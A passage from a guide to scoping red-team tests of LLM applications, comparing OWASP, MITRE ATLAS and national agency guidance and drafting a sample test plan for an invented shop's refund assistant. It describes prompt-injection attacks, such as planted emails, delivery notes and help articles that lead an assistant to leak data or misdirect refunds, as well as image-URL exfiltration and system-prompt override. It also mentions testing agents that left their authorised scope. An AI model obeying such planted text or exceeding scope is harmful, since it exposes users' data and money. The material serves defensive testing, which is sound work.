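MITRE's descriptions closely fit the last two steps. *Data from AI Services* covers agents with access to data sources their users cannot reach directly. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers data that leaves through a seemingly legitimate action, such as sending an email.

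The middle step contains a conventional access-control flaw, which CWE calls missing authorization. The tester can demonstrate it without a malicious email, by logging in as the worker and asking the assistant for the price list. If the assistant provides the list, any employee could get it the same way. A team that looked only for prompt injection might report the email and miss the authorization flaw.

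Repairing the file search would not stop the attack completely, because the outsider could still ask for a file that the worker is allowed to open, such as a staff rota with telephone numbers. The tester should therefore try the email with both a forbidden file and a permitted one. If the repair works, the attempt with the forbidden file will fail, but the other may still succeed. If it does, the shop would also need a control on the email tool, such as asking the worker to confirm any new outside recipient.

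Removing the email tool might not be enough either. In what MITRE calls LLM Response Rendering, the attacker gets the assistant to include an image in its reply, with the stolen text in the image's web address. The worker's software fetches the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker's server without a click. This involves improper output handling, one of the ten risks on OWASP's list.

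The example also shows a limit of the OWASP guide's suggestion that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. Only employees can log in to this assistant, but anyone with the worker's email address can send it text.

The labels serve different readers. OWASP's entries help a manager see which kinds of risk the attack involves. The ATLAS identifiers help the people who monitor the shop's systems look for similar attacks. The ordinary weakness labels are usually the most useful to developers, because they show what to repair. The report should describe the email attack as one finding with several labels, since counting each label separately would make it look like three attacks. The missing permission check should be a separate finding because it is dangerous even without the email and needs its own repair.

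### Does "OWASP coverage" mean anything?

Promising "full OWASP Top 10 coverage" can turn a list of risks into a pass/fail checklist, though it is an easy way for a firm to offer the clear result that clients like. The firm could send one prompt for each entry and mark all ten as passed if every prompt fails. By the formula behind the rule of three, one failed attempt is consistent with an attack that works up to 95% of the time.

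The ten entries also work poorly as pass/fail criteria. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a property of the design, and misinformation can happen without an attacker, so passing would mean something different for each. The entries don't cover every ordinary web flaw either, such as the path traversal in NLWeb.

OWASP's procedures support much of this criticism. The guide warns that generative AI test results are not simply pass or fail, and recommends statistical thresholds and continued monitoring. The AI Exchange has testers report how often an attack succeeds. Maccherone goes further and argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh each time. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and learning from them. That is good advice for mistakes the shop can reverse. But detection comes too late once a price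 list has reached a competitor, so the shop also needs firm limits.

The reply to this objection is that a shared list gives buyers and testers a common minimum. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that, in the consultancy's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". On this view, lacking a list can itself lead to superficial testing. A shop that has never bought an AI test may not know to ask about its document index. If two firms bid and only one mentions vector weaknesses, a shop with the list at least knows to ask the other why it left them out.

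Both arguments have some force, and the client and tester can largely satisfy both by writing their objectives and attacker profiles first, then comparing the resulting plan with the list. If nothing in the plan corresponds to an entry, they should either add a test or record why the risk does not apply. They can then use the list to find gaps without basing the whole assessment on it.

The contract then needs to define "coverage." The AI Exchange recommends agreeing beforehand on minimum coverage, including which layers the tester will examine, how deeply, and with how many attack inputs. For vector and embedding weaknesses, the shop's tester might promise 40 queries from each of two customer accounts and a check that deleted documents disappear from the index. The tester might also state that the test excludes attempts to reconstruct text from the index's stored numbers. A rival firm can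 then price the same work, and the shop can later check whether the tester did it.

The contract should also give the list's full name and year, because OWASP has a much older Top 10 for web applications and the numbering of the LLM list changes between editions. Item five was improper output handling in the 2025 edition and is data and model poisoning in the 2026 edition, so a company that reused last year's contract wording could pay for the wrong test.

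## What do national agencies recommend, and how do the documents compare?

Government agencies also publish guidance on testing and securing AI systems, and a client may prefer it to the OWASP documents if its own customers or regulators want an official source. Little of it is binding. The Japanese and Singaporean guides advise on how to test, while the German and British ones mostly advise companies on how to build and defend a system. NIST's taxonomy of attacks mainly describes threats and possible defences. A European standard from ETSI contains requirements, but a company must meet them only if it claims to comply or a contract or law requires it to. GSA's manual sets rules for the agency's own penetration tests.

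A client and tester can make any of this advice binding by putting it in their contract. They should name the parts that apply, because much of the guidance only recommends that a company consider something, and a tester can consider an attack without trying it.

### Japan's three processes

Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers a test from the first proposal to checks on the repairs. Its main readers are companies that develop or provide LLM applications, especially the managers who run the product and the executives who approve the work. The institute treats AI red teaming as an extension of conventional security testing and recommends SP 800-115 for the conventional part. Version 1.10, from March 2025, divides the work into three processes with 15 steps:

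- **Planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5):** the company decides to hold the test, finds the money and people, writes a plan, prepares the test environment and agrees whom to tell if something goes wrong.
- **Planning and conducting attacks (steps 6 to 10):** the red team works out what could go wrong and how an attacker could cause it, carries out the attacks, keeps records and cleans up.
- **Reporting and improvement (steps 11 to 15):** the testers report what happened, the product's managers assess the effect on the business, and the company makes repairs and checks them.

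An outside firm joins in step 2 if the company lacks the expertise to do the work itself. The institute wants the contract to cover confidential information, security measures, a ban on subcontracting and, where necessary, audits of the firm. It also suggests a clause on liability for problems that the test causes. The ban on subcontracting could lead to a dispute if the tester uses another company's language model, so the contract should specify whether this counts as subcontracting.

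### What the plan should contain

The testers first find out how the client obtained its model. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes four cases: the client built the model, fine-tuned another organisation's model, runs an open-source model with or without fine-tuning, or uses a model through another company's API. The testers then check where the model's output goes, what the model reads, and whether an attacker could influence its training. For example, if another system runs the output as a database query or a command, an attack on the model may become an attack on that system.

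This also determines how much the tester can see. The institute chooses between black-box and white-box testing separately for each component. The shop's tester could read the refund software's code but would have to treat a rented model as a black box. The institute also counts grey-box testing as a kind of white-box testing, which is another reason to list what the tester will receive instead of relying on the label.

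The plan should set a "confirmation level", meaning how far the tester must go to prove a weakness. The tester may have to show only that an attack is possible, provide evidence that it is likely to work, or carry it out. At the cheapest level, the tester might just check whether the client has installed a software version with a known flaw. Stating the level in the scope is useful because a client who pays for the cheapest one might otherwise expect the tester to demonstrate an attack, such as obtaining a refund.

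The institute advises against denial-of-service attacks on commercial services, including any single request heavy enough to exhaust one. This could affect the shop's plan to measure its most expensive requests. Ten requests costing 60p each are unlikely to exhaust a large provider, but the tester should check the provider's limits before looking for costlier ones.

Before the attacks begin, the testers collect the accounts, keys and logs they need, and ask for changes to any monitoring that would otherwise fill up with alerts. They also agree on criteria for stopping and resuming the test. The institute asks them to prepare for the possibility of a real attack occurring during the test, since staff who expect strange activity could easily mistake it for part of the exercise.

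### Who takes part, and when

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that the person who plans and conducts the attacks be independent of the product's manager. But that manager supplies the technical information, provides the test environment and has a say in the scope and duration. The manager's involvement is hard to avoid, because nobody else knows the product as well. It is also risky, because the manager probably has a release date to meet and may prefer a short test. The organization could reduce the risk by having a more senior manager approve any exclusions from the scope.

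The red team should also include experts in the product's field. For a healthcare application, the institute suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. The shop could invite someone who handles disputed refunds and would know what false claims customers already make. If the test might affect neighbouring systems, people who understand those systems should join too. The organisation's risk managers can help judge the damage.

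The first test should normally happen before release. The institute recommends starting the risk analysis while the company is still designing the application, when changes cause less rework. After release, the company should test periodically and when something important changes, such as the system prompt, the security measures or the model's training.

If the shop edits its system prompt every week, it can't go through all 15 steps each time. The institute allows later tests to focus on one part of the system or one kind of attack. The shop might rerun its refund attacks after each edit and commission a full test once a year.

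### From a risk to an attack

The Japan AI Safety Institute separates risk scenarios (what could go wrong, where, and what harm would follow) from attack scenarios (how an attacker would make it happen). For the shop, the risk might be that a stranger receives a customer's refund, and one attack would be to plant an instruction in a delivery note.

The tester checks three parts of each attack scenario: whether the malicious text can get past the input filters or into a document the model reads, whether the model then produces the harmful output, and whether that output gets past later checks and does damage. If the delivery note makes the assistant request a refund but the payment software refuses it, the attack has succeeded in the first two parts and failed in the third.

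The risk scenarios must cover seven subjects: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. A client that follows the guide literally is therefore ordering much more than a penetration test. The client can set a low standard for subjects that matter little to its product, but it should tell the tester which ones before agreeing a price.

Sometimes the team will drop a scenario for ethical, legal or social reasons. If the risk is high, the institute still wants the scenario included in the report.

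The attacks have three stages. The testers try many general-purpose prompts on the model, adapt the promising ones to the application, and then attack the whole system. Automated tools can handle much of the first stage, but the institute warns that they mark many failed attacks as successful, so an expert has to check the results.

Because a model's answers vary, the parties should define success and set the number of tries in advance. An annex from the Japan AI Safety Institute similarly recommends trying the same attack several times. Neither document gives a number or a way to calculate one.

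### The trial behind version 1.10

The institute based the first version, published in September 2024, on existing documents and industry practice. It then decided that companies needed more practical advice on planning and conducting attacks, so it ran a trial and used the results to revise the guide.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド 別添* (2025) is the final report on a red-teaming exercise against a retrieval-based assistant that a company's employees used for security work. The assistant searched an internal document store and gave the results to a language model. The report lists 17 participants, only five of whom planned and conducted the attacks. The others included the product's managers, experts in its field or in data science, and staff responsible for security and risk.

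The company set its standards to suit the product. It wanted strict control of harmful content, but its security staff sometimes needed to read about hacking methods. An explanation of a hacking technique could therefore be a correct answer, while information about chemical weapons would be a failure. A test using a standard set of forbidden prompts could have counted the hacking explanation as a successful attack.

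The team wrote seven risk scenarios, 21 attack scenarios and 70 attack procedures. It ran 61 of those procedures, plus 12 that it revised and 27 that it added during the test. Seven of these 100 succeeded or may have succeeded: four original, one revised and two new. If the team had kept to its prepared list, it would have missed three of the seven, including the only sign that the system prompt could leak. A fixed-price contract should therefore leave the tester some time to improvise.

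The Japan AI Safety Institute grouped the seven results into three weaknesses: users could override the system prompt, the application did not properly filter confidential documents, and part of the system prompt might leak. The institute rated the first two as medium risks and the third as low.

The trial is good evidence that the procedure is workable, but weaker evidence about how secure such assistants are. The team had assumed in advance that the document store contained a misfiled confidential document and a tampered one, so that some attacks could succeed. The result shows that a user could find a misfiled confidential document, but not how often employees misfile them. According to the final report, the team did not prove that every apparent success was real, and other weaknesses may exist.

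It is harder to justify the team's decision not to run the three attack scenarios in which an employee reads documents without permission. According to the risk table in the Japan AI Safety Institute's annex, the planners lowered the feasibility of this attack because the environment did not manage access permissions. There was no permission check to bypass, but its absence may be the most important finding, and the final report recommends adding one. If the shop's tester finds that the refund tool never checks who owns an order, the tester should report that rather than remove the attack from the plan.

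The scoring method also needs care. It gives one to three points for the harm an attack could do and one to three for how easily an attacker could carry it out, then adds them:

Risk score = impact + feasibility

A score of 5 or 6 requires action on the current system, a 3 or 4 requires action either now or when the company next replaces the system, and a 2 requires none. Most of the risks from overriding the system prompt scored 4, with high impact and low feasibility, even though the testers had just overridden it. The scale rates feasibility by the skill, knowledge and access an attacker needs and, like CVSS, leaves out the measured success rate.

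The ratings also depend on what the assistant could do. It did not pass its output to other systems, and staff reviewed its answers before showing them to customers. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that new functions could make some of the risks more serious. The shop's assistant already has such a function, a refund tool that acts on the model's output.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has since addressed agents in a companion guide on what to evaluate, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026). For the July 2026 revision, the institute collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents and added a subject called observation and control. An evaluator checks whether the company can observe and control high-risk actions, such as deleting files or gaining extra privileges, and whether the agent sends harmful requests or confidential data to outside systems. The seven subjects in the red-teaming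 guide do not include these checks, so a client with an agent should use both documents.

### NIST and Germany's BSI

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks is most useful for describing the attacker. Its categories of access, knowledge and goals are more precise than the Japanese guide's access points, such as the internet, an office or a data centre. But it is a reference work on attacks and defences, so the client still has to decide how many attempts the tester gets and who must give permission.

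NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a voluntary companion to the agency's framework for managing AI risks. It suggests actions for managing twelve risks, one of which is information security. Others include false statements, harmful bias and environmental effects. The profile recommends red teams with varied backgrounds and expertise, and advises organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them, but it does not provide rules of engagement.

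A request for a test "in line with NIST" could therefore refer to any of three documents, so the contract should give the title of the one intended. SP 800-115 helps the parties organise a test, the taxonomy helps them describe attacks, and the profile helps a company manage risks, many of which a penetration tester would never examine.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* in November 2025 for developers and IT managers who use language models trained by others. BSI uses "evasion attack" to mean manipulated input that changes the behaviour of a finished model, including prompt injections and jailbreaks. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists evasion separately from prompt injection, and its example of evasion is an altered picture of a panda that an image classifier mistakes for a gibbon. If a contract excludes "evasion attacks", BSI's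 definition could rule out almost everything the client wants to test, while the Japanese usage could rule out almost nothing.

BSI mainly recommends defences, such as filtering content from outside sources and asking users to confirm an action. A tester can design an attack against each one. If the shop asks customers to confirm refunds, for example, the tester can check whether a malicious delivery note changes the wording of the confirmation, so that a customer approves a payment to somebody else. The client still has to supply the success criterion and the authorisation.

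### Britain, ETSI and Singapore

David C's article on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why a client should limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. It offers design advice rather than a test plan. The centre's earlier *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), written with the American agency CISA and other partners, recommend releasing an AI system only after a suitable security evaluation, such as red teaming, but leave the details of the evaluation to the company.

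The British government also wrote a voluntary code of practice on AI security, which became the basis for ETSI's European standard *EN 304 223*. One of the standard's 13 principles covers testing. Developers must test models, applications and systems before releasing them, and the organisations that operate a system must test it before deployment, with the developers' help. Both "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills, but this is a recommendation, so a company could comply with the testing requirement without hiring an outside firm.

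This division of duties suits products with several suppliers. The shop adapted a rented model into an assistant and also runs it, so it probably has both sets of duties. It can ask the model provider for relevant test results, but those results won't show whether the refund tool checks who owns an order. ETSI leaves the practical terms of the test to the parties, so a company can't use the standard as a Permission to Test.

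Singapore's IMDA gives more practical help with choosing components and test prompts. It suggests how many prompts to use for each topic, which is more specific than the Japanese guide's call for an agreed number of tries. However, IMDA's numbers refer to different prompts, not repeats of one attack. Its kit is voluntary, and a client testing an agent has to add tests for tools and permissions.

### Where the documents leave gaps

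The table compares the documents on the five decisions that the client and tester have to make, and on reporting.

| Decision | PTES and SP 800-115 | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | Agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Machines, addresses and applications, with exclusions | Layers of an LLM application, including retrieval and tools | No scope, but techniques show which components attackers use | Japan: the whole application, sorted by who supplies each part. Singapore: five typical components |
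| Attacker | User role and knowledge of the system | Realistic threat models for each application | Aims and techniques, but no limits on time or money | NIST: access, knowledge and goals. Japan: where the attack enters |
| Success | Access gained and harm to the business | Success rates and statistical thresholds | No criteria | Japan: criteria and number of tries agreed beforehand, but no figures |
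| Technique | Permitted and prohibited activities, written for human testers | Test procedures for each layer | Detailed catalogue with frequent updates | NIST: classes of attack. Germany: defences to test. Japan: manual, automated and AI-agent testing, but no limits on the agents' access |
| Authorisation | Signed permission and third-party consent | Rules of engagement, but no substitute for signed permission | Nothing | Japan: management approval, a contract and suppliers' terms. ETSI: a duty to test |
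| Reporting | Contents and timing of reports | Success rates, new alerts and repeatable tests | Shared names for techniques | Japan: the tester's factual report, then the client's report on business impact |

The largest gap is in the criteria for attack success. OWASP calls for statistical thresholds and the Japanese guide calls for an agreed number of tries, but neither specifies the number. A firm could follow the Japanese guide, agree to three tries of each attack, and still have a 94% chance of missing one that works 2% of the time. The omission is reasonable, because the right number depends on how much harm one success would do, which only the client can judge.

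The documents also fail to connect authorisation with how an LLM application works. PTES requires consent from third parties, but its procedure starts from a list of machines. The Japan AI Safety Institute follows information through the application, which makes it easier to see that a delivery note could lead the assistant into the courier's system. However, it only asks the red team to follow suppliers' terms and notify organisations that the attack might affect, and notifying the courier does not give the tester permission to attack its system. The parties need to trace where an attack could go, as the Institute does, and then get consent from the owner of each system on the route, as PTES requires.

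The third gap is in the rules for testers who use AI agents. PTES and SP 800-115 are older than these agents. The Japanese guide recommends using agents to supplement human experts and notes that they need skilled operators, but it does not restrict which systems the agents can reach. Agents have since left the authorised scope in experiments and broken into real organisations during evaluations. A client that copies its rules from any of these three documents should add network limits, restricted credentials and a way to stop the agent.

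## What does a complete scope document look like?

Rules of engagement let a test team carry out defined activities "without the need for additional permissions", according to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*. This suggests that a complete scope document should let testers work through the whole assessment without asking what is allowed, except where the document requires them to ask.

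The shop, the testing firm and the terms they agree in the example below are all invented. The shop's assistant reads order records and customers' emails to the support address. It searches a help library and can issue refunds of up to £100 without staff approval. It replies only in the chat window, and an outside provider hosts its model. Two testers will attack a copy of the assistant from 11 to 20 January 2027.

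### Components and permissions

| Component | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window and its API | In | Every customer can reach them |
| System prompt, filters and model settings | In, to read but not change | The testers need to know which defence stopped an attack |
| Order records | In, with 200 invented orders | The assistant could show or refund the wrong one |
| Support inbox | In, as a separate test inbox | Anyone can write to it |
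| Help library and its index | In, as a separate copy | Staff can edit what the assistant reads |
| Refund tool | In, including direct calls | It should check the order's owner even if the model doesn't |
| Model, reached through the assistant | In | The shop chose it and can restrict it |
| Model provider's servers and safeguards | Out | The shop can't authorise attacks on them |
| Payment company's system | Out, replaced by a dummy | The company refused consent |
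| Live assistant | Out, except to compare its settings with the copy's | A successful attack could cost real money |
| Support staff | Out | This test concerns the software |

The shop attaches five records:

- a Permission to Test, signed by the operations director, that names the firm, the systems, the dates and the permitted kinds of attack
- the cloud host's testing rules, saved on 1 December and checked again on the first morning
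- an email in which the model provider agrees to prompt injection against the shop's own tools and names the firm and the test account
- the payment company's refusal, which explains the dummy
- a data-processing contract with the firm, in case a real customer's details appear by accident

### Attackers and success criteria

| Attacker | Starting access | Scenarios | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
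| Logged-in customer | Ordinary accounts A and B, and no knowledge of the system prompt | 5 | A is logged in, and the dummy payment system refunds B's order or the reply contains B's invented street name |
| Outsider with an email address | One outside mailbox, and B's order number from a discarded parcel label | 4 | B asks where a parcel is, and the dummy payment system sends a refund to the card named in the outsider's email |
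| Dishonest help-library editor | One editor's normal account, which can't issue refunds | 3 | B asks about an order that is too old to return, and the dummy payment system refunds it |

Each scenario combines one attacker, one route and one aim. In the customer's five scenarios, A claims to have B's permission, gives B's order number, spreads the request over ten messages, changes language, or puts an instruction in the box for return reasons.

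In SecureLayer7's *AI red teaming*, the client writes the objective, the firm writes the attack plan, and both approve the plan before the first attack. The shop follows the same process for the twelve scenarios. It also decides in advance that a single confirmed refund to the wrong person requires a fix, even if the attack rarely works.

### The number of runs

The testers have a third of a day to develop the attack for each scenario. They then fix its wording and run it 50 times, each time in a new conversation:

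12 scenarios × 50 runs = 600 runs

If all 50 runs of a scenario fail, the attack could still work about 6% of the time, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 50). At that rate, 100 attempts to steal a £100 refund would yield £600 on average. The application therefore needs a daily limit on refunds even after a clean result, and the testers should also check that limit.

If all 600 runs fail, the firm can report an upper bound of 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, only for the average success rate across the twelve scenarios. One attack could still work 6% of the time if the other eleven never worked.

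### The time budget

| Work | Tester-days |
|---|---|
| Kick-off, access, and checks that the safety limits work | 1.5 |
| Design review, and direct tests of the tools, index and ordinary software | 3 |
| Developing attacks, at ⅓ day for each of 12 scenarios | 4 |
| Running the attacks and reading the logs | 1.5 |
| Clean-up | 0.5 |
| Report and presentation | 2.5 |
| Total | 13 |

With the 20% margin that PTES advises, this becomes 13 × 1.2 = 15.6 tester-days. Two testers working eight days each provide 16.

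PTES calls it extremely unethical to bill for unworked time, so if nothing interrupts the test, the firm should spend the remaining billed time on something useful to the shop. It could show the shop's staff how the attacks worked, or spend longer on a weakness it had nearly exploited.

The security company Snyk publishes a typical timeline for testing a single agent or a small group of agents. It allows half a day each for kick-off, design review and the final presentation, four or nine days for testing, and one day for a retest. Without the retest, the total is 5.5 or 10.5 days, compared with 13 days in the shop's plan, which also leaves out a retest. The shop's plan includes 8.5 days of testing, close to Snyk's longer option. But Snyk doesn't state how many testers work each day, so a client comparing quotes should ask for each quote in tester-days.

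### The query budget

The testers also need a budget for the assistant's model. Anthropic's *Customer support agent* recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for support chat and says the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 may suit applications that use retrieval or tools and need quick replies. The shop budgets for Opus, the more expensive of the two, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

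The number of tokens is harder to estimate. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* put an average support conversation at about 3,700 tokens. Newer Claude models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens, which brings the figure to about 4,800. The shop's assistant may also run its model four times in one conversation, to find the order, search the inbox, request the refund and write the reply. Each run processes the earlier text again. The shop therefore allows 20,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per conversation, and the testers will check this estimate on the first day:

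(20,000 × $4 + 1,500 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.11

The testers may need up to 600 comparison runs without an attack, 50 for each scenario in which the attack succeeds. They also have 150 conversations per scenario for developing attacks, or 1,800 in all. The total is 3,000 conversations, which cost $330. The shop sets the limit at $400, about 20% above that.

The same conversations would cost $8.25 with Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku, and its GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much as Opus, so a different provider would not make the test much more expensive. But Haiku costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. If the shop used Haiku, the testers should check whether a customer could push a conversation past that length.

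Based on these figures, 50 runs seems too few to test for the outcomes the shop fears most. Another 250 runs of one scenario would cost $27.50 and lower the upper bound from 6% to 1%. Software can create the test orders and start the conversations, so the extra runs would take little of the testers' time.

### Sample clauses

The clauses below cover techniques, limits and stop conditions.

1. The testers may send attacks through the chat window and the API, email the test inbox, edit the copied help library, and call the refund tool directly.
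2. The testers must ask the shop's security lead before they switch off a filter or combine two attackers. The lead will answer within two working hours. No answer means no.
3. The testers must not flood any system, deceive staff, try to defeat the model provider's own safeguards, or contact any system that the component table does not mark "in".
4. The testers may run an AI agent only on a machine that can reach the copy and the agent's model but nothing else. Only the shop can extend the scope, and only in writing.
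5. The testers may start five conversations a minute, and may spend $80 a day and $400 in total on the assistant's model.
6. The testers must put a unique code in every email and article they plant, and remove them all by 20 January. The shop will then search for the codes.
7. The testers must stop the affected tests and telephone the security lead if a real customer's data appears, a message or payment leaves the copy, the model provider sends a warning, or spending reaches a limit. The security lead decides when to resume.
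8. The testers must stop all work if they find signs of a real intruder. Only the operations director can restart the test.
9. If the model provider blocks a run, the testers must report it separately and not count it among the 50.
10. If an attack opens a way into an excluded system, the testers must record the route, go no further and tell the shop.
11. The testers will do extra work only after both sides sign a description of it, at the hourly rate in the contract.

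The spending limits in clause 5 also cap the cost of accidents. At five conversations a minute, a faulty script would spend $33 an hour and reach the daily limit in under two and a half hours.

Clause 9 is necessary because some providers block messages themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes safeguards that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses in real time. A run blocked by the provider is good for the shop, but it doesn't show whether the shop's own defences would have stopped the attack.

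Clause 10 follows cph-sec's *Scoping an Engagement*, a chapter of an online red-teaming handbook. The chapter tells testers to pause and consult the client when a vulnerability leads out of scope. Clause 11 follows PTES, which warns that informal requests for extra work are hard to prove in a dispute.

### If the assistant can email outsiders

Suppose that, before signing, the shop decides to let the assistant email anyone, so that it can ask couriers and manufacturers about a customer's complaint. That one change would alter much of the document.

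| Part | Original | With outgoing email |
|---|---|---|
| Components | No way to send email | Email tool in scope, connected to a test mail server |
| Permissions | No mail company involved | Mail company's consent, if its servers carry test messages |
| Scenarios | 12, or 600 runs | 15, or 750 runs |
| Time | 13 days, or 15.6 with the margin | 15 days, or 18 with the margin |
| Model budget | $330, with a $400 limit | $412.50, with a $500 limit |
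| Techniques | No rule about recipients | The mail server delivers only to the firm's test mailboxes |
| Stop conditions | Any message that leaves the copy stops the affected tests | Delivery to any other address stops all email tests, and the shop disables the tool |
| End date | 20 January | 21 January |

The two additional days consist of one day to develop three more attacks, half a day to set up the mail server, and half a day for the extra runs and logs.

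Each attacker gets one new scenario. The customer tries to make the assistant send a stranger a fraudulent message from the shop's address. The outsider asks the assistant to forward B's address. The editor adds a line to a help article telling the assistant to copy every complaint to an outside mailbox.

The outsider benefits most from the change. Previously, this attacker could send an email but couldn't see what the assistant did with it. Now the assistant may reply, so the outsider can learn from each answer and try again. The testers should therefore let this attacker hold an email conversation instead of sending a single message.

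The new success criterion also has to treat blocked messages differently from blocked refunds. If the refund tool rejects a request, the attack has failed, because the same check will protect the live assistant. But the restriction on recipients exists only for the test, so the attack succeeds if the assistant tries to send B's invented street name to an address outside the shop's approved contacts, even if the mail server blocks the message. If the testers counted only delivered messages, they would miss this flaw.

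The refund criteria stay the same. The model provider's consent also stays the same if it covers both the email tool and the refund tool.

### What published templates omit

Devansh's template is the most complete of those published, with nine sections: summary, architecture, components in scope, test cases, exclusions, methods, rules of engagement, deliverables, and timeline with contacts. It covers almost everything in the shop's document. The summary should define "passing", but Devansh doesn't suggest a measurable criterion or a number of attempts. The rules of engagement require testers to report critical findings immediately, but don't specify when testers must stop.

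HackerOne's eight scoping questions don't cover attackers, success criteria, the model provider's permission or stop conditions. HackerOne settles the test's boundaries when the work starts, when the client may already have agreed to a price.

The handbook from cph-sec has better stop conditions. Its chapter *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* includes a sample statement of work for a customer-support model much like the shop's. The chapter warns against leaving out success metrics, but the sample covers only the objective, scope, timeline and deliverables. *Scoping an Engagement* includes a question about whether the model can send email, which would have caught the shop's late change, but it gives no method for working out how a "yes" affects the attackers, runs or days.

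The handbook is also inconsistent about the provider's permission. cph-sec's *Introduction to AI Red Teaming* warns that most providers prohibit adversarial testing without authorisation, but neither of the other two chapters includes a line for it. A client could complete their checklists and still lose its account with the provider once testing starts.

cph-sec's *Building an AI Red Team Program* has a one-page scope sheet that gives a reason for each decision, which the shop's component table copies. However, it has separate columns for "in scope" and "out of scope", and the entry for social engineering is "No" under "out of scope". Read literally, that permits testers to deceive staff, although the reason beside it tells them not to attack the developers. A single status column avoids this mistake.

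The same sheet excludes denial-of-service attacks because they cost money and prove "nothing new". It is reasonable to exclude flooding a server on those grounds, but the rule would also prevent testers from measuring a few expensive requests, which the shop's spending limits allow.

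## What can a client conclude from the report?

A test report is evidence about one version of an application, which particular people attacked in particular ways for a limited time. If the shop's testers obtain a wrongful refund, the shop knows the attack works. It learns much less if all 600 runs fail, and how much it learns depends on details that reports often leave out.

### Four published assessments

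Some clients publish only a summary. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for one of its AI products covers the tests and their scope but none of the findings. Three other companies have allowed more detail.

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack on Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant. Perplexity, which makes Comet, hired the security firm to attack the browser before launch.

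Meta commissioned two reviews of a WhatsApp service in which a language model summarises private messages. The service is meant to keep those messages secret even from Meta's engineers. Trail of Bits published its review as *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group published its review as *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

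ExpressVPN hired the testing firm Cure53 to examine ExpressAI, a chat product with similar privacy promises. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

| | Comet (Trail of Bits) | WhatsApp (Hess and colleagues) | WhatsApp (Bakos Lang and colleagues) | ExpressAI (Heiderich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
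| Access | Pre-launch browser; access to code not stated | Source code, documents and running machines | Source code and development systems | Source code and a staging copy |
| Time | Not stated | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days to check repairs | 115 person-days | 22 days, with five testers |
| Main attacker | Owner of a web page that the assistant reads | Meta insider with physical access | Meta itself, including its administrators | Web attackers, and intruders already inside the servers |
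| Left out | Not stated | Physical tampering, suppliers' software, full analysis of the software that runs the model | Suppliers' services and outside code | No list of exclusions, but no work on prompt injection |
| Findings | Five exploits, all stealing Gmail messages | 28, eight of high severity | 21 | 19, three of high severity |
| Repairs | Perplexity says it closed the gaps | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed | 13 fixed, 4 declined, 2 false alarms |

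The Comet account supports its main conclusion, that a hostile web page could steal email from the browser as it was in April 2025. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how reliably the exploits worked. It also doesn't describe a retest.

Chaikin and Sahib later described another prompt injection flaw in Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. Their employer, the browser company Brave, disclosed it on 20 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Attackers could use text hidden in a web page to steal users' passwords, and other researchers had reported more flaws by October. Trail of Bits did not necessarily miss these flaws, because Perplexity may have changed the browser after April. But a client who took "gaps closed" to mean that Comet was secure would have been wrong within months.

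The two WhatsApp reviews suit Meta's main question, whether its own staff could read users' messages, but they are much weaker evidence about the model's behaviour. For example, a hostile message in a group chat might tell the model to add a false claim to the summary. Neither the ten questions that Hess and colleagues list as their goals nor the seven assurances that Bakos Lang and colleagues evaluated directly cover this. Bakos Lang and colleagues did read the system prompts and judged that none "appeared susceptible to subtle manipulation". They report no number of attempts, so this judgement is better read as an expert opinion on the wording than as a test result.

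ExpressAI's report has a similar gap. Its five work packages cover the website, the servers, the protected environment that runs the model, the encryption and the cloud settings. In the report, "injection" mostly refers to malicious documents and database queries. Cure53 concluded that the product meets its stated privacy objectives, and the scope largely supports this for encryption and isolation. However, the conclusion covers only those stated objectives. The testers found that someone who learned a user's password might be able to decrypt old chats, but ExpressVPN had decided that preventing this was not a design goal.

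Press coverage can make such reports sound broader than they are. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* called NCC Group's review a pass, although the firm warns that its services do "not guarantee the security of a system". heise online's *Writing Help* added the two firms' findings together and reported 49 vulnerabilities. At least 13 of those were only informational, and both firms appear to have reported at least one of the same problems, which was that old software images never expired.

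### What does "found nothing" mean?

One working example proves that an attack is possible. If the testers find nothing, that result depends on the testers as much as on the product. No test can show that the product is secure, because that would require ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

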